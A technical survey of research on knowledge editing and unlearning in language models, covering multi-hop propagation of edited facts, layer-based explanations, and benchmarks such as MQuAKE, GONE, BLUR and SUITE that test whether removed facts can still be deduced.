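| New chain | WALL-E, James Watt, University of Glasgow, Beijing |
| Questions | "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?" and two rewordings |
| Answers | Emeryville before, Beijing after |

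The chains come from Wikidata, use 37 relations and well-known entities, and include only facts that GPT-J could recall. ChatGPT wrote the three questions for each record. A model passes a record if it answers any one of them correctly, which is lenient. A model with an independent one-in-five chance of answering each wording correctly would pass about 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the records.

| Set | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
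|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 4,879 | 2,535 | 1,804 | 9,218 |
| Real changes | 1,421 | 445 | 2 | 1,868 |

The real changes come from comparing Wikidata in April 2021 with Wikidata in April 2023, and include changes such as a new head of government. Zhong and colleagues ran their tests on 3,000 records from the counterfactual set. They corrected this selection in 2024 because edits in different records conflicted.

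On the corrected selection, they report these results for GPT-J, in percent, with each record's edits made to a fresh copy of the model:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Records with every hop recalled | Chains answered directly | Chains answered with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, old answers | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
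| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

On the real changes, ROME and MEMIT inserted every fact, but the edited models directly answered only 0.3% of the chains.

Some of the drop has nothing to do with chaining. After ROME's edits, GPT-J recalled every hop in 84.6% of the records, and before editing it answered 40.5% of the chains. If it had remained as good at chaining as before, we would expect roughly 0.846 × 0.405 = 34%. The actual 7.4% is far lower, so forgotten hops and weak reasoning explain only part of the failure. (This estimate assumes that the new chains are no harder than the old ones, which is doubtful.)

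### The order of the layers

The usual explanation starts from where a weight edit takes effect. ROME and its relatives attach the new fact to the key that the model forms, in a fairly early layer, at the end of the subject's name. Suppose an edit moves Orvel from Graz to Linz, and the prompt is "The city where Mara Lindt's employer is based is". The unedited model seems to complete such a prompt like this:

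1. In the early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes the employer, it retrieves Orvel.
2. In the middle layers, information about Orvel passes to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, at that last token, it retrieves the city where Orvel is based.

The word "Orvel" isn't in the prompt, so no token produces the key the edit is attached to. By the time the model has identified the company as Orvel, the computation has passed the edited layer and can't return to it. The later layers still hold the old fact, and the model answers "Graz".

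Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found this order in unedited models. They used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon. To find the layer at which the model identified the bridge, they copied its internal state into a second prompt that made it describe the entity the state encoded. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed.

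They also copied states from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the model had more layers left to finish its reasoning. In up to 66% of the failed cases, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. They picked the best pair for each case afterward, so the result shows that the model had the information it needed, but it doesn't show that a practical fix would work that often.

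Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, related editing to the order in which the bridge and the answer appear across layers. In GPT-J, information about the bridge peaked at the last token in layers 15 to 17, and the answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the bridge's signal made the answer less probable, mainly through feed-forward layers 17 to 21. They then edited facts with PMET, a method related to MEMIT, and compared two-hop questions with the edit in the first hop to those with the edit in the second.

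For example, after an edit that makes Hartford the capital of Spain, "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is" has the edit at the first hop, and the prompt names Spain. "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is" has it at the second hop and doesn't name Spain. In November 2026, Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, made the same comparison with AlphaEdit on newer models:

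| Method and model | Accuracy, edit at the first hop | Accuracy, edit at the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| PMET, GPT-J | 64.3% | 2.9% |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 9% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 30% | 6% |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen3-8B | 39% | 12% |

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared the components of GPT-2 Large that matter for "Crysis 2 → Crytek → English" with those that matter for "Crytek → English" alone. The components that mattered only for the longer chain were mostly in the middle and late layers. An edit whose location is chosen using single-hop prompts is likely to miss them.

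### Writing the same fact at several depths

If the layer is the problem, putting the fact in a deeper layer should help with second hops and hurt first hops. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) tested this by using ROME on GPT-J to edit the first hop of 240 two-hop questions and the second hop of 359. Example answers in the prompt encouraged the model to reply without writing out its reasoning.

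| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first hop edited | Two-hop accuracy, second hop edited | CounterFact specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

The single-layer rows match the prediction, but even at layer 20 second-hop accuracy is only 10%. One reason is that a deep edit depends more on the exact wording of the prompt. The keys for an original and a reworded prompt had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25. After an edit at layer 20, the model gave the new fact for only about 30% of reworded single-hop questions.

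The remedy in the last row, *redundant editing*, writes the same fact into six layers. It raises the average of the two accuracies from 16.1% to 31.6%. He and colleagues attribute the gain to better handling of rewordings and to more routes that the reasoning can take.

Some of the gain may arise because the edited model produces the new object too readily. When the edit is at the second hop, that object is also the answer to the whole question, so such a model will score well. A specificity of 17% means that the model preferred the new object on most questions about neighbouring subjects, where it was wrong. When the edit is at the first hop, the new object is only the bridge, and there the six edits lowered accuracy from 28.3% to 23.3%. He and colleagues also found that the bridge often displaced a final answer that the model would otherwise have got right, in 29.8% of such cases after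 an edit at layer 5 and in 55.8% after all six edits.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, IFMET, makes a second edit in deeper layers and uses a two-hop prompt to find the value to store. On a subset of MQuAKE, it answered 28.4% of the chains, against 15.9% for PMET alone. A deep edit with the ordinary prompt gave 17.7%, and the two-hop prompt applied to early layers gave 15.1%, so the method needs both changes. On the full 3,000 records, IFMET also raised accuracy from 12.1% to 20.2% on questions with the edit at the start of the chain, a gain that excessive repetition of the new object would not explain. However, Zhang and colleagues built the two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's triples, which may make the training resemble the test.

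### When the new object is only the bridge

Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. Shi separated questions whose answer is the edit's new object from questions where the new object is only a step towards the answer, which is a fact the model already had. Lindt's move to Tessam would give a question of the second type, like those under RippleEdits' first compositionality criterion. Plain fine-tuning got 81% to 89% of the first type right. On 213 questions of the second type, it got 30% right on each of the three models, although the models recalled the edited facts almost perfectly.

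Shi traced this to the model's internal state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". After fine-tuning gave a person a new country, Qwen2.5's state in a late layer was closer to its state for the new country than to its state for the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before the edit. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output the new name without making it treat the phrase as referring to the new country.

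Replacing that state with the model's own representation of the new entity raised accuracy on sentence-completion questions from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Inserting the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model can still perform the second hop, but that the edit gives it the wrong starting point.

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the edited model to produce the right state. For an edit to Lindt's employer, it adds the loss

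$$L_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h-e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

where *h* is the edited model's state at the end of "the employer of Mara Lindt" and *e* is the original model's state at the end of "This is about Tessam". Another term keeps the states for other people's employers where they were. The training uses no multi-hop questions, but accuracy on the 213 questions rose to between 62% and 71%. The unedited models answered only 51% to 54% of the corresponding chains with their own facts.

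LEGIBLE still changes more facts that should stay the same than AlphaEdit does. On Qwen2.5, LEGIBLE preserved 66% of the correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, while AlphaEdit preserved 98%.

Separating the questions also makes an earlier method look weaker. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on small reasoning tasks about each new fact, using invented properties such as "Japan is colored green". Llama-3-8B then answered 57.3% of MQuAKE's counterfactual chains correctly, compared with 17.6% after ROME's edits. On Shi's 213 questions, CaKE scored 27% to 34%, about the same as plain fine-tuning. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from questions whose final answer is the new object.

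### ReCoE's other kinds of reasoning

Not all reasoning follows a chain. If someone asks how many people in the invented graph work for Orvel, the answer falls from two to one after the edit, and the model has to count. Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, built ReCoE to test six such schemes with 5,037 questions. The table shows how often a 13-billion-weight Tülu model moved from the true answer to the new one when it wrote out its reasoning. All figures are percentages:

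| Scheme | Example | New facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | Largest city in British Columbia | 71.8 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Comparative | Which spirit has at most 35% alcohol | 66.3 | 30.8 | 18.7 |
| Sorting | Three cities in order of size | 18.6 | 14.4 | 0.6 |
| Counting | Number of Beethoven's symphonies | 60.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Aggregation | States and provinces in North America | 25.9 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
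| Subtraction | How many more provinces Mexico has than Canada | 25.3 | 7.0 | 5.1 |

Hua and colleagues then examined the written reasoning for three things: whether the edit had made the new facts more probable than the old ones, whether the model recalled the new facts while reasoning, and whether its conclusion followed from what it recalled. Fine-tuning mostly succeeded on the first and third, but the relevant facts that fine-tuned models wrote down were often not the edited versions.

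MEMIT did badly on all three. The share of coherent reasoning fell from 87.4% to 15.1% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 89.7% to 15.4% on the larger one. A model that can't reason coherently will fail any reasoning test, so MEMIT's scores are weak evidence about whether its edits propagate. ReCoE's facts are also messier than the subject-relation-object triples MEMIT was designed for.

Even with the new facts in the prompt, the model got only 18.6% of the sorting questions right, so most failures on sorting after an edit could come from an inability to sort. The superlative questions are better evidence against the edits, because the model could usually answer them when the new facts were in the prompt.

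### Controls for reasoning ability

A score on multi-hop questions is hard to interpret without further tests:

| Result | Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the edit | The model could never do this chain | Ask the same chain before the edit and score the old answer |
| Wrong after the edit | It doesn't recall one of the facts | Ask about each hop separately after the edit |
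| Right before the edit | It memorised the final answer | Leave out the starting entity or a relation and ask again |
| Right after the edit | It produces the new object everywhere | Use questions whose answer is a different entity |
| Right after the edit | It wrote out the steps | Require a direct answer as well |
| Right after the edit | The prompt or a retrieval system supplied the edit | Remove the supplied facts and ask again |

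Yao and colleagues' results show why the first two matter. Unedited Llama-3-8B recalled 79.0% of the single hops in MQuAKE's counterfactual set but answered only 27.0% of the chains. After ROME's edits, it recalled 86.8% of the single hops and answered 17.6% of the chains. The edited model does worse at chaining, but by much less than the gap between 86.8% and 17.6% suggests.

With the same controls, AlphaEdit's first-hop edits look fairly good. The edited models scored 46% to 53% on Shi's 213 questions, close to the unedited models' scores with their original facts. Of the chains a model had answered correctly before the edit, 60% to 66% still worked afterward. The total stayed nearly level because some chains that had failed with the old fact succeeded with the new one.

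The pre-edit score can also be misleading. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may link the start and end of a chain directly. Fanta and Atlanta appear together 25,834 times in Wikipedia, so a model can say where Fanta's manufacturer has its headquarters with little reliance on the fact that Coca-Cola makes Fanta. Such shortcuts raise the score before an edit and preserve the old answer after it. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of multi-hop editing failures to these shortcuts.

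Biran and colleagues excluded prompts that a model could still answer with part of the chain missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". Using invented facts rules out memorised answers altogether. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned two invented facts failed to combine them without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Records that edit two linked facts may therefore be harder for reasons unrelated to the quality of either edit.

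### Methods that break the question into steps

Zhong and colleagues' solution, MeLLo, does not change the model's weights. It prompts the model to split the question into parts and give a provisional answer to each. For each answer, MeLLo retrieves the most similar edit from a memory and prompts the model to check whether the two conflict. For Lindt, the model would first answer "Orvel", then change its answer to "Tessam" after MeLLo retrieved the edit. The model would then get Lyon and France from its own weights.

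With GPT-J and one record's edits at a time, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the counterfactual chains correctly, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with written steps. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo answered 52.1% of the counterfactual chains and 91.1% of those based on real changes. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) describes a more recent method that uses a similar prompt, with instructions to break the question down and follow the supplied edits strictly.

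High scores from such methods show that a model can follow a procedure and can use its unedited facts once it has the right bridge. They don't show that the weights contain the new fact, and with MeLLo the weights still hold the old one. Low scores can also reflect the procedure. When Yao and colleagues ran MeLLo on Llama-3-8B, it got only 16.5% of the single hops right, barely more than its 16.1% on whole chains.

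Writing out the steps can also help a model whose weights do contain the edit. Once the model writes "Orvel", an edit attached to that name can take effect. On MQuAKE's real changes, writing out the steps raised MEND's accuracy from 16.0% to 38.2%, not far below the 46.8% that unedited GPT-J scored on the old answers when it also wrote out the steps. That is a success for someone who only needs a correct answer, even though the edited model usually fails when it has to answer directly.

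## Whether an unlearned fact can still be deduced

The difficult question after an edit is what follows from the new fact, while after unlearning it is whether the old fact can be deduced from what the model still reveals. Suppose a model no longer names Orvel when asked where Mara Lindt works, however the question is worded. It passes every test of F1 alone, but if it still names her as Orvel's chief chemist (F5), a user can deduce her employer from that answer.

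Removing F5 as well closes this route, at the price of her job title. It may not be enough. Suppose the model has also learned two facts from outside the list of eight:

- F9: (Mara Lindt, works for the same company as, Tomas Birk)
- F10: (Tomas Birk, is a laboratory technician at, Orvel)

F9 and F6 together imply F1, and F10 implies F6. To block this route too, someone has to remove either F9 or both F6 and F10:

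| Facts removed | What the model loses besides F1 |
|---|---|
| F1, F5, F9 | Lindt's job title, and the link between her and Birk |
| F1, F5, F6, F10 | Lindt's job title, and Birk's employer and job |

Either removal prevents the deduction, and neither deletes a fact unnecessarily. But the removal in the bottom row deletes Birk's employer from the model, which nobody asked for.

### Minimal sets of facts to remove

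Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made this idea precise. Let *K* be the facts a model holds, *R* a set of rules, and Ω(*K*, *R*) everything that follows from the facts by the rules, including the facts themselves. A method that removes the set *U* achieves *deep unlearning* of a fact *k* if

$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\;R)$$

A removal set is *minimal* if removing only part of it would leave the unlearned fact deducible. A minimal set may not have the fewest facts possible. The sets in both rows above are minimal, though one has three facts and the other four.

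Two scores follow from this. Recall is the share of a minimal set *U*\* that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that survived:

$$\text{recall}=\max_{U^{*}}\frac{|U\cap U^{*}|}{|U^{*}|}\qquad\qquad\text{accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus U^{*})\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^{*}|}$$

Suppose a method removes F1, F5 and, by accident, Lindt's birthplace (F4). It removes two of the three facts in the top row and two of the four in the bottom row, so its recall is the higher share, 67%. Seven of the ten facts lie outside the top row and six of them survive, so its accuracy is 86%. Despite these fairly high scores, her employer can still be deduced from F6 and F9. Any recall below 100% means that the target can still be deduced, because a removal that blocks every route must contain at least one whole minimal set.

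Wu and colleagues trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then unlearned 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Deep unlearning means removing enough facts that the target can't be deduced from the rest. Finding the minimal set of facts that best matches what a method removed can be computationally intractable, so they sampled minimal sets. Their algorithm takes each way of deriving the target, removes one of its premises at random, repeats the process for the removed premise, and finally restores any fact that didn't need to be removed. It found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts, and deep unlearning of a single fact could require removing more than ten.

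The table shows accuracy after recall reached at least 80%. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the target, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% |
| Llama2-7b | 77% | 69% | 64% |
| Llama3-8b | 72% | 74% | 63% |

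Getting most of the way to forgetting one fact therefore meant losing at least 23% of the others. The 80% threshold is lenient because it includes cases in which the target can still be deduced. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss of other facts. The losses were mostly among related facts. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

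These models are old, and the rules are stricter than most real evidence. Under one rule, a husband's child is also his wife's child, which is fine in an invented family but wrong for stepchildren.

### Evidence weaker than a rule

Even after someone removes F1, F5 and F9, the model may retain the fact that Lindt's employer is in Graz. Orvel is the only Graz company in its remaining facts. No rule yields F1 from these two facts, but they make Orvel the best guess for Lindt's employer.

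Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, built a test that counts such evidence. They start at the target's subject and ask the unlearned model to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" to candidate triples. The candidates come from YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph with over a million triples. Each triple the model accepts with enough confidence leads to a new entity, and the search continues from there for up to three steps. The accepted triples form the target's *supporting subgraph*.

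They measure confidence by entropy, after adjusting the model's probabilities so that they better match how often it is right:

$$H=-\sum_{i}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where *i* runs over the three options. A triple enters the subgraph if the model picks "Yes" and *H* is at most 1. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.57 and the triple goes in. With 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, it is 1.37 and the triple stays out. The choice of threshold matters, since a stricter one discards more of the weak evidence and makes unlearning look more effective.

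A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then acts as the judge. It receives only the subgraph and rates from 0 to 5 how confidently it can infer the target. The unlearning score is the average proportional fall in that rating, so a fall from 4 to 1 counts as 0.75. For comparison, Wei and colleagues computed the same score from the target triple alone, as an isolated test would. These are some of their results for Llama-3-8B, where NegGrad+ is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and SCRUB trains the model to match its original self everywhere except on the forget set:

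| Method | Training text | Score, target alone | Score, supporting subgraph | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | questions | 0.796 | 0.622 | 26.2% |
| NegGrad+ | questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |
| SCRUB | questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| NPO with LoRA | questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| NPO with LoRA | sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |

Wei and colleagues report that the score fell by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half. These are relative falls, and the largest are from scores that were already close to zero. The fall in the bottom row is 94%, but the method had barely worked even on the isolated test. Among the twelve settings with an isolated score above 0.6, the fall ranges from 2% to 31%. It is often small there because the method had also removed much of the knowledge around the target, leaving little to deduce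 it from.

Some of the judge's inferences are guesses rather than deductions. One model seemed to have forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but the judge inferred this from two other triples, which state that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. An architect can be known for working with a company without having designed all its buildings, so this is a good guess at most. If the fact is meant to be secret, though, even a good guess may be harmful. On 50 targets, the judge's ratings agreed closely with those of three PhD students, who tended to miss routes in the larger subgraphs.

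### What it costs to cut every route

If the target can be deduced from its supporting facts, one could unlearn all of them. Wang, Niu and colleagues tried this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) on two much larger models, using 100 facts from the Harry Potter books that could each be deduced by many routes. They compared it with removing the targets alone and with removing a *minimum cut*, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every route found. A fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so between F6 and F9 this method would favour removing whichever the model is less sure of.

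These are their results with NPO. The route score is near 1 when at least one fact on each supporting route has failed, so it isn't comparable with the judge's score above.

| Model | Facts removed | Route score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | targets only | 0.794 | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | targets and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 64.7% | 87.8% |
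| Qwen3.5-27B | targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 77.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | targets only | 0.568 | 89.7% | 74.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma4-31B | targets and minimum cut | 0.700 | 90.0% | 71.2% |

The perfect score on Gemma came with severe damage. Every nearby answer changed and the model failed the whole reasoning test, although its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 76.0% to 73.2%. The minimum cut avoids most of this damage but breaks far fewer routes. One reason may be that the search missed many routes. It found 1,376 valid ones on Gemma, while a graph built from the books contained 2,794.

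On Qwen, unlearning only the targets broke most of the routes for deducing them. Some targets may support one another, or the unlearning may have unintentionally damaged related facts. A high route score can therefore come from imprecise forgetting as well as from selectively removing the facts that support a deduction. Cutting routes also became less effective as the number of targets grew, with the average route score over five methods falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

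A cut that removes facts the model is unsure of may still remove facts that users need. If the model is unsure of Birk's employer but Birk's customers often ask for it, the calculation picks the wrong fact to remove.

### Old facts that survive an edit

An old fact can also remain deducible after an edit. If an edit changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, the model may still answer that he is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is at Hogwarts. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) tests for this with *implication chains*, sequences of simple questions that lead from the subject to the old object. Unlike MQuAKE, it asks about each hop separately and checks whether the model's answers still link the two.

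Its benchmark, KnowGIC, has 1,406 chains of one to five steps. The researchers drew them from the models' own written reasoning and corrected them by hand. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the original answer at a step, and let *R* be the product of these probabilities along a chain, with *R*′ for the same product after the edit. For chains of length *n*, the *indirect fact recovery* score is

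$$\text{IFR}=\frac{\sum_i \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\cdot\dfrac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose someone edits Lindt's employer to Tessam and tests two chains. The direct question now yields "Orvel" a tenth as often as before. The two-step chain through Birk keeps 80% of its strength, because the model still mostly gives Birk as Lindt's colleague and always gives Orvel as his employer. The score is (0.1 + 0.8/√2) / (1 + 1/√2) = 0.39.

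In the Harry Potter case, AlphaEdit made Llama-3-8B answer "Ilvermorny" to the direct question, but 80 of the 100 chains to Hogwarts still worked at least some of the time. Over the whole benchmark the same model gave these results, where preservation is the average share of strength that facts about other subjects kept:

| Method | Success on the edit | IFR | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 95.8% | 0.509 | 0.890 |
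| MEMIT | 79.2% | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| ROME | 83.3% | 0.134 | 0.685 |

ROME scores best on IFR, but probably by damaging facts it should preserve. A chain fails if any link fails, and an edit gets the same credit whichever link it breaks. Lindt's move to Tessam should break the link between her and Birk and leave Birk's employment unchanged. An edit that instead makes the model forget where Birk works also stops it from deducing Orvel, so it scores just as well. ROME's low preservation suggests that much of its success comes from such damage, as Baser and colleagues also suspect.

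### Asking the unlearned model indirectly

The tests so far combine separate answers to see what follows from them. Another kind of test asks the unlearned model a single question that gets at the fact indirectly. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, March 2026) is a benchmark of such questions. For each target fact from Wikidata, it has a direct question, two paraphrases, an *inverse* question that gives the object and asks for the subject, two two-hop questions and one three-hop question. The unlearning methods train only on the direct question.

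The forgetting score is higher when a response contains fewer of the words in the listed answer. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. ICU changes the prompt instead of the weights. NEDS, the researchers' own method, adds training on neighbouring facts to NPO.

| Method | Direct | Paraphrase | Inverse | Multi-hop | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
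| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| ICU | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

NPO's results show how much an isolated test can miss. NPO removed about 61% of the direct answers the untouched model could give, 33% of the multi-hop answers and only 12% of the inverse ones. The inverse result fits Meng and colleagues' warning that changing a fact in one direction leaves the reversed sentence unchanged.

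Scores after unlearning need to be compared with the untouched model's. Before any unlearning, Mistral-7B already scored 0.582 as having "forgotten" the multi-hop answers, so much of NPO's 0.998 there can't be credited to unlearning. ICU's high scores on Llama come largely from refusals, which made up 71.5% of its responses.

Most multi-hop questions in such benchmarks follow a chain of facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, by Qian, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026), added five other forms of reasoning and measured the proportional fall in accuracy for each. If a model answered 80% of one kind of question correctly before unlearning and 20% after, it was counted as having forgotten 75%. This is part of their table for Llama-3.1-8B. PALU, another unlearning method, concentrates its changes on the first tokens of an answer.

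| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| PALU | 21.0% | 11.3% | 78.6% | 14.6% |

No form of question is the hardest for every method, so a benchmark with only chains can favour one method over another. The elimination results need some caution because, if a question names the candidates and rules out all but one, a model can answer it without having kept the fact.

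A model that answers all these questions wrong may still have the knowledge. Qian and colleagues found that seemingly forgotten answers can often be recovered, and that multi-hop answers are often easier to recover than direct ones.

### Retained facts that lie far from the target

A model that forgets too much passes every test for leaks, so it is just as important to test the facts it should keep. GONE cautiously limits these to facts that have the same subject as the target but a different kind of relation, and whose object is more than three links from the target's object. (This distance evidently excludes the path through the shared subject, which would always connect the two objects in two links.) For Lindt, her birthplace in Porto would qualify, but Birk's job at Orvel would not.

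This rule is sensible because it keeps facts that give the target away out of the retain set, but it also removes the facts that unlearning is most likely to damage. Wu and colleagues found more damage to family facts than to biographical ones, and Huang and colleagues found that editing did more damage close to the edit. A high score on GONE's retained facts is therefore weak evidence that facts close to the target were unharmed.

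On Llama-3-8B, four unlearning methods raise the score on the retained facts, with NPO raising it from 0.728 to 0.938. The model presumably didn't learn people's birthplaces through unlearning, but the score measures how many words of the listed answer appear in the response, so a change in wording could raise it. Some methods also train on facts to keep, but gradient ascent doesn't, and it still raised the score on Mistral-7B from 0.653 to 0.834. Comparing each answer with the one the same model gave before unlearning would show what had changed. The score alone could rise even if the model lost some facts, because its answers about others could match the listed wording more closely.

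### Questions that mix what to forget and what to keep

Separate lists of questions can also hide damage. Thaker and others argued in a 2024 position paper, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, that small changes to the test questions undo many apparent successes. In one experiment, they tested a model that had unlearned hazardous biology on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but replaced a wrong option with a term from the forget set. The model's accuracy dropped sharply, even though the right answers stayed the same.

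*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a benchmark. One of its algebra questions, about the degree of a field extension, includes "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, among the wrong options. Other prompts combine two questions, such as what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and what the bear king's realm is called in a different series of novels. Unlearned models gave much less of the knowledge they should have kept when answering these pairs than when answering the second question alone. Simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones.

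Few people ask about two unrelated novels at once, so the pairs are better evidence that unlearning is fragile than of how often it would fail in use. In a more natural case, Hu and colleagues also ask whether a model that has unlearned biological weapons should still answer whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but its active ingredient is botulinum toxin, which can be used as a weapon. The question belongs on both the list of things to forget and the list of things to keep, but a benchmark with one right answer per question can put it on only one.

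*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, July 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark that tries to separate in detail the facts a model should forget from those it should keep. It covers four topics, including the Challenger disaster and Steve Jobs's medical history. Each topic has 25 facts to forget, tested with direct, reverse and indirect questions in many wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of the wordings brings it out. The facts to keep are grouped into 16 levels by their distance from the topic. The closest level for Challenger covers the shuttle's history before the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Other questions share only the form of a forget question (how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres) or only a word with it (the depth of the Challenger Deep).

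The researchers first unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B using only direct questions and a coarser retain set. The table gives the share of facts each model still knew:

| Method | To forget: direct | To forget: direct or indirect | To forget: reverse | To keep: closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
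| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |

RMU pushes the model's internal state in a random direction on forget-set text. The resulting model still gives the facts when asked about "the disaster of January 1986", and it also fails to answer questions about the shuttle's first flight, which it should have kept. With 25 facts to forget, each is worth four percentage points, so small gaps between methods mean little.

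Part of the problem was the training data. When Peleg and colleagues trained the methods on SUITE's own, more finely divided examples, the share of facts that NPO left accessible to at least one kind of question fell from 96% to 12%. For gradient ascent with a retain loss, overall performance on the facts to keep rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. RMU still left every fact accessible. The gains on reverse questions came partly from SUITE's training set, which includes reverse questions in other wordings but no indirect questions. Counting only direct and indirect questions, the share of facts NPO left accessible fell less, from 28% to 12%.

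SUITE's indirect questions mostly describe the topic in other words, so they test whether the model can still recall the fact, not whether the fact can be deduced from others. For example, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff. If a model refuses to give that figure but still gives the times of liftoff and break-up, a user can work it out by subtraction.

### When a deducible fact can stay

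One could object that facts anyone can deduce from public information don't need removing. On this view, if Orvel's website lists Mara Lindt as chief chemist, deleting F5 from a model protects nobody and makes the model worse. Whether the objection is right depends on why someone wants F1 removed.

The objection is right when the purpose is to remove the influence of particular records. Wu and colleagues mention work that aims for a model trained without one person's data. If Lindt withdraws a questionnaire that names her employer, a model trained without it could still learn F5 from the website and infer the rest. Demanding more would mean deleting Orvel's records because of Lindt's request. The objection also mostly holds when a publisher wants a model to stop reproducing a novel. Many reviews and summaries imply that two characters are siblings, and removing that fact would not stop the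 model from copying passages.

It is weaker when the purpose is to keep something secret. Each supporting fact may be public while the conclusion is not, for example when a person's appointments and travel together suggest an illness. A stranger needs time and effort to put such clues together, but a model can do it in one reply. In such cases, the supporting facts and the judge's good guess both matter. But removing the conclusion from the model achieves little if it is already on a company's front page.

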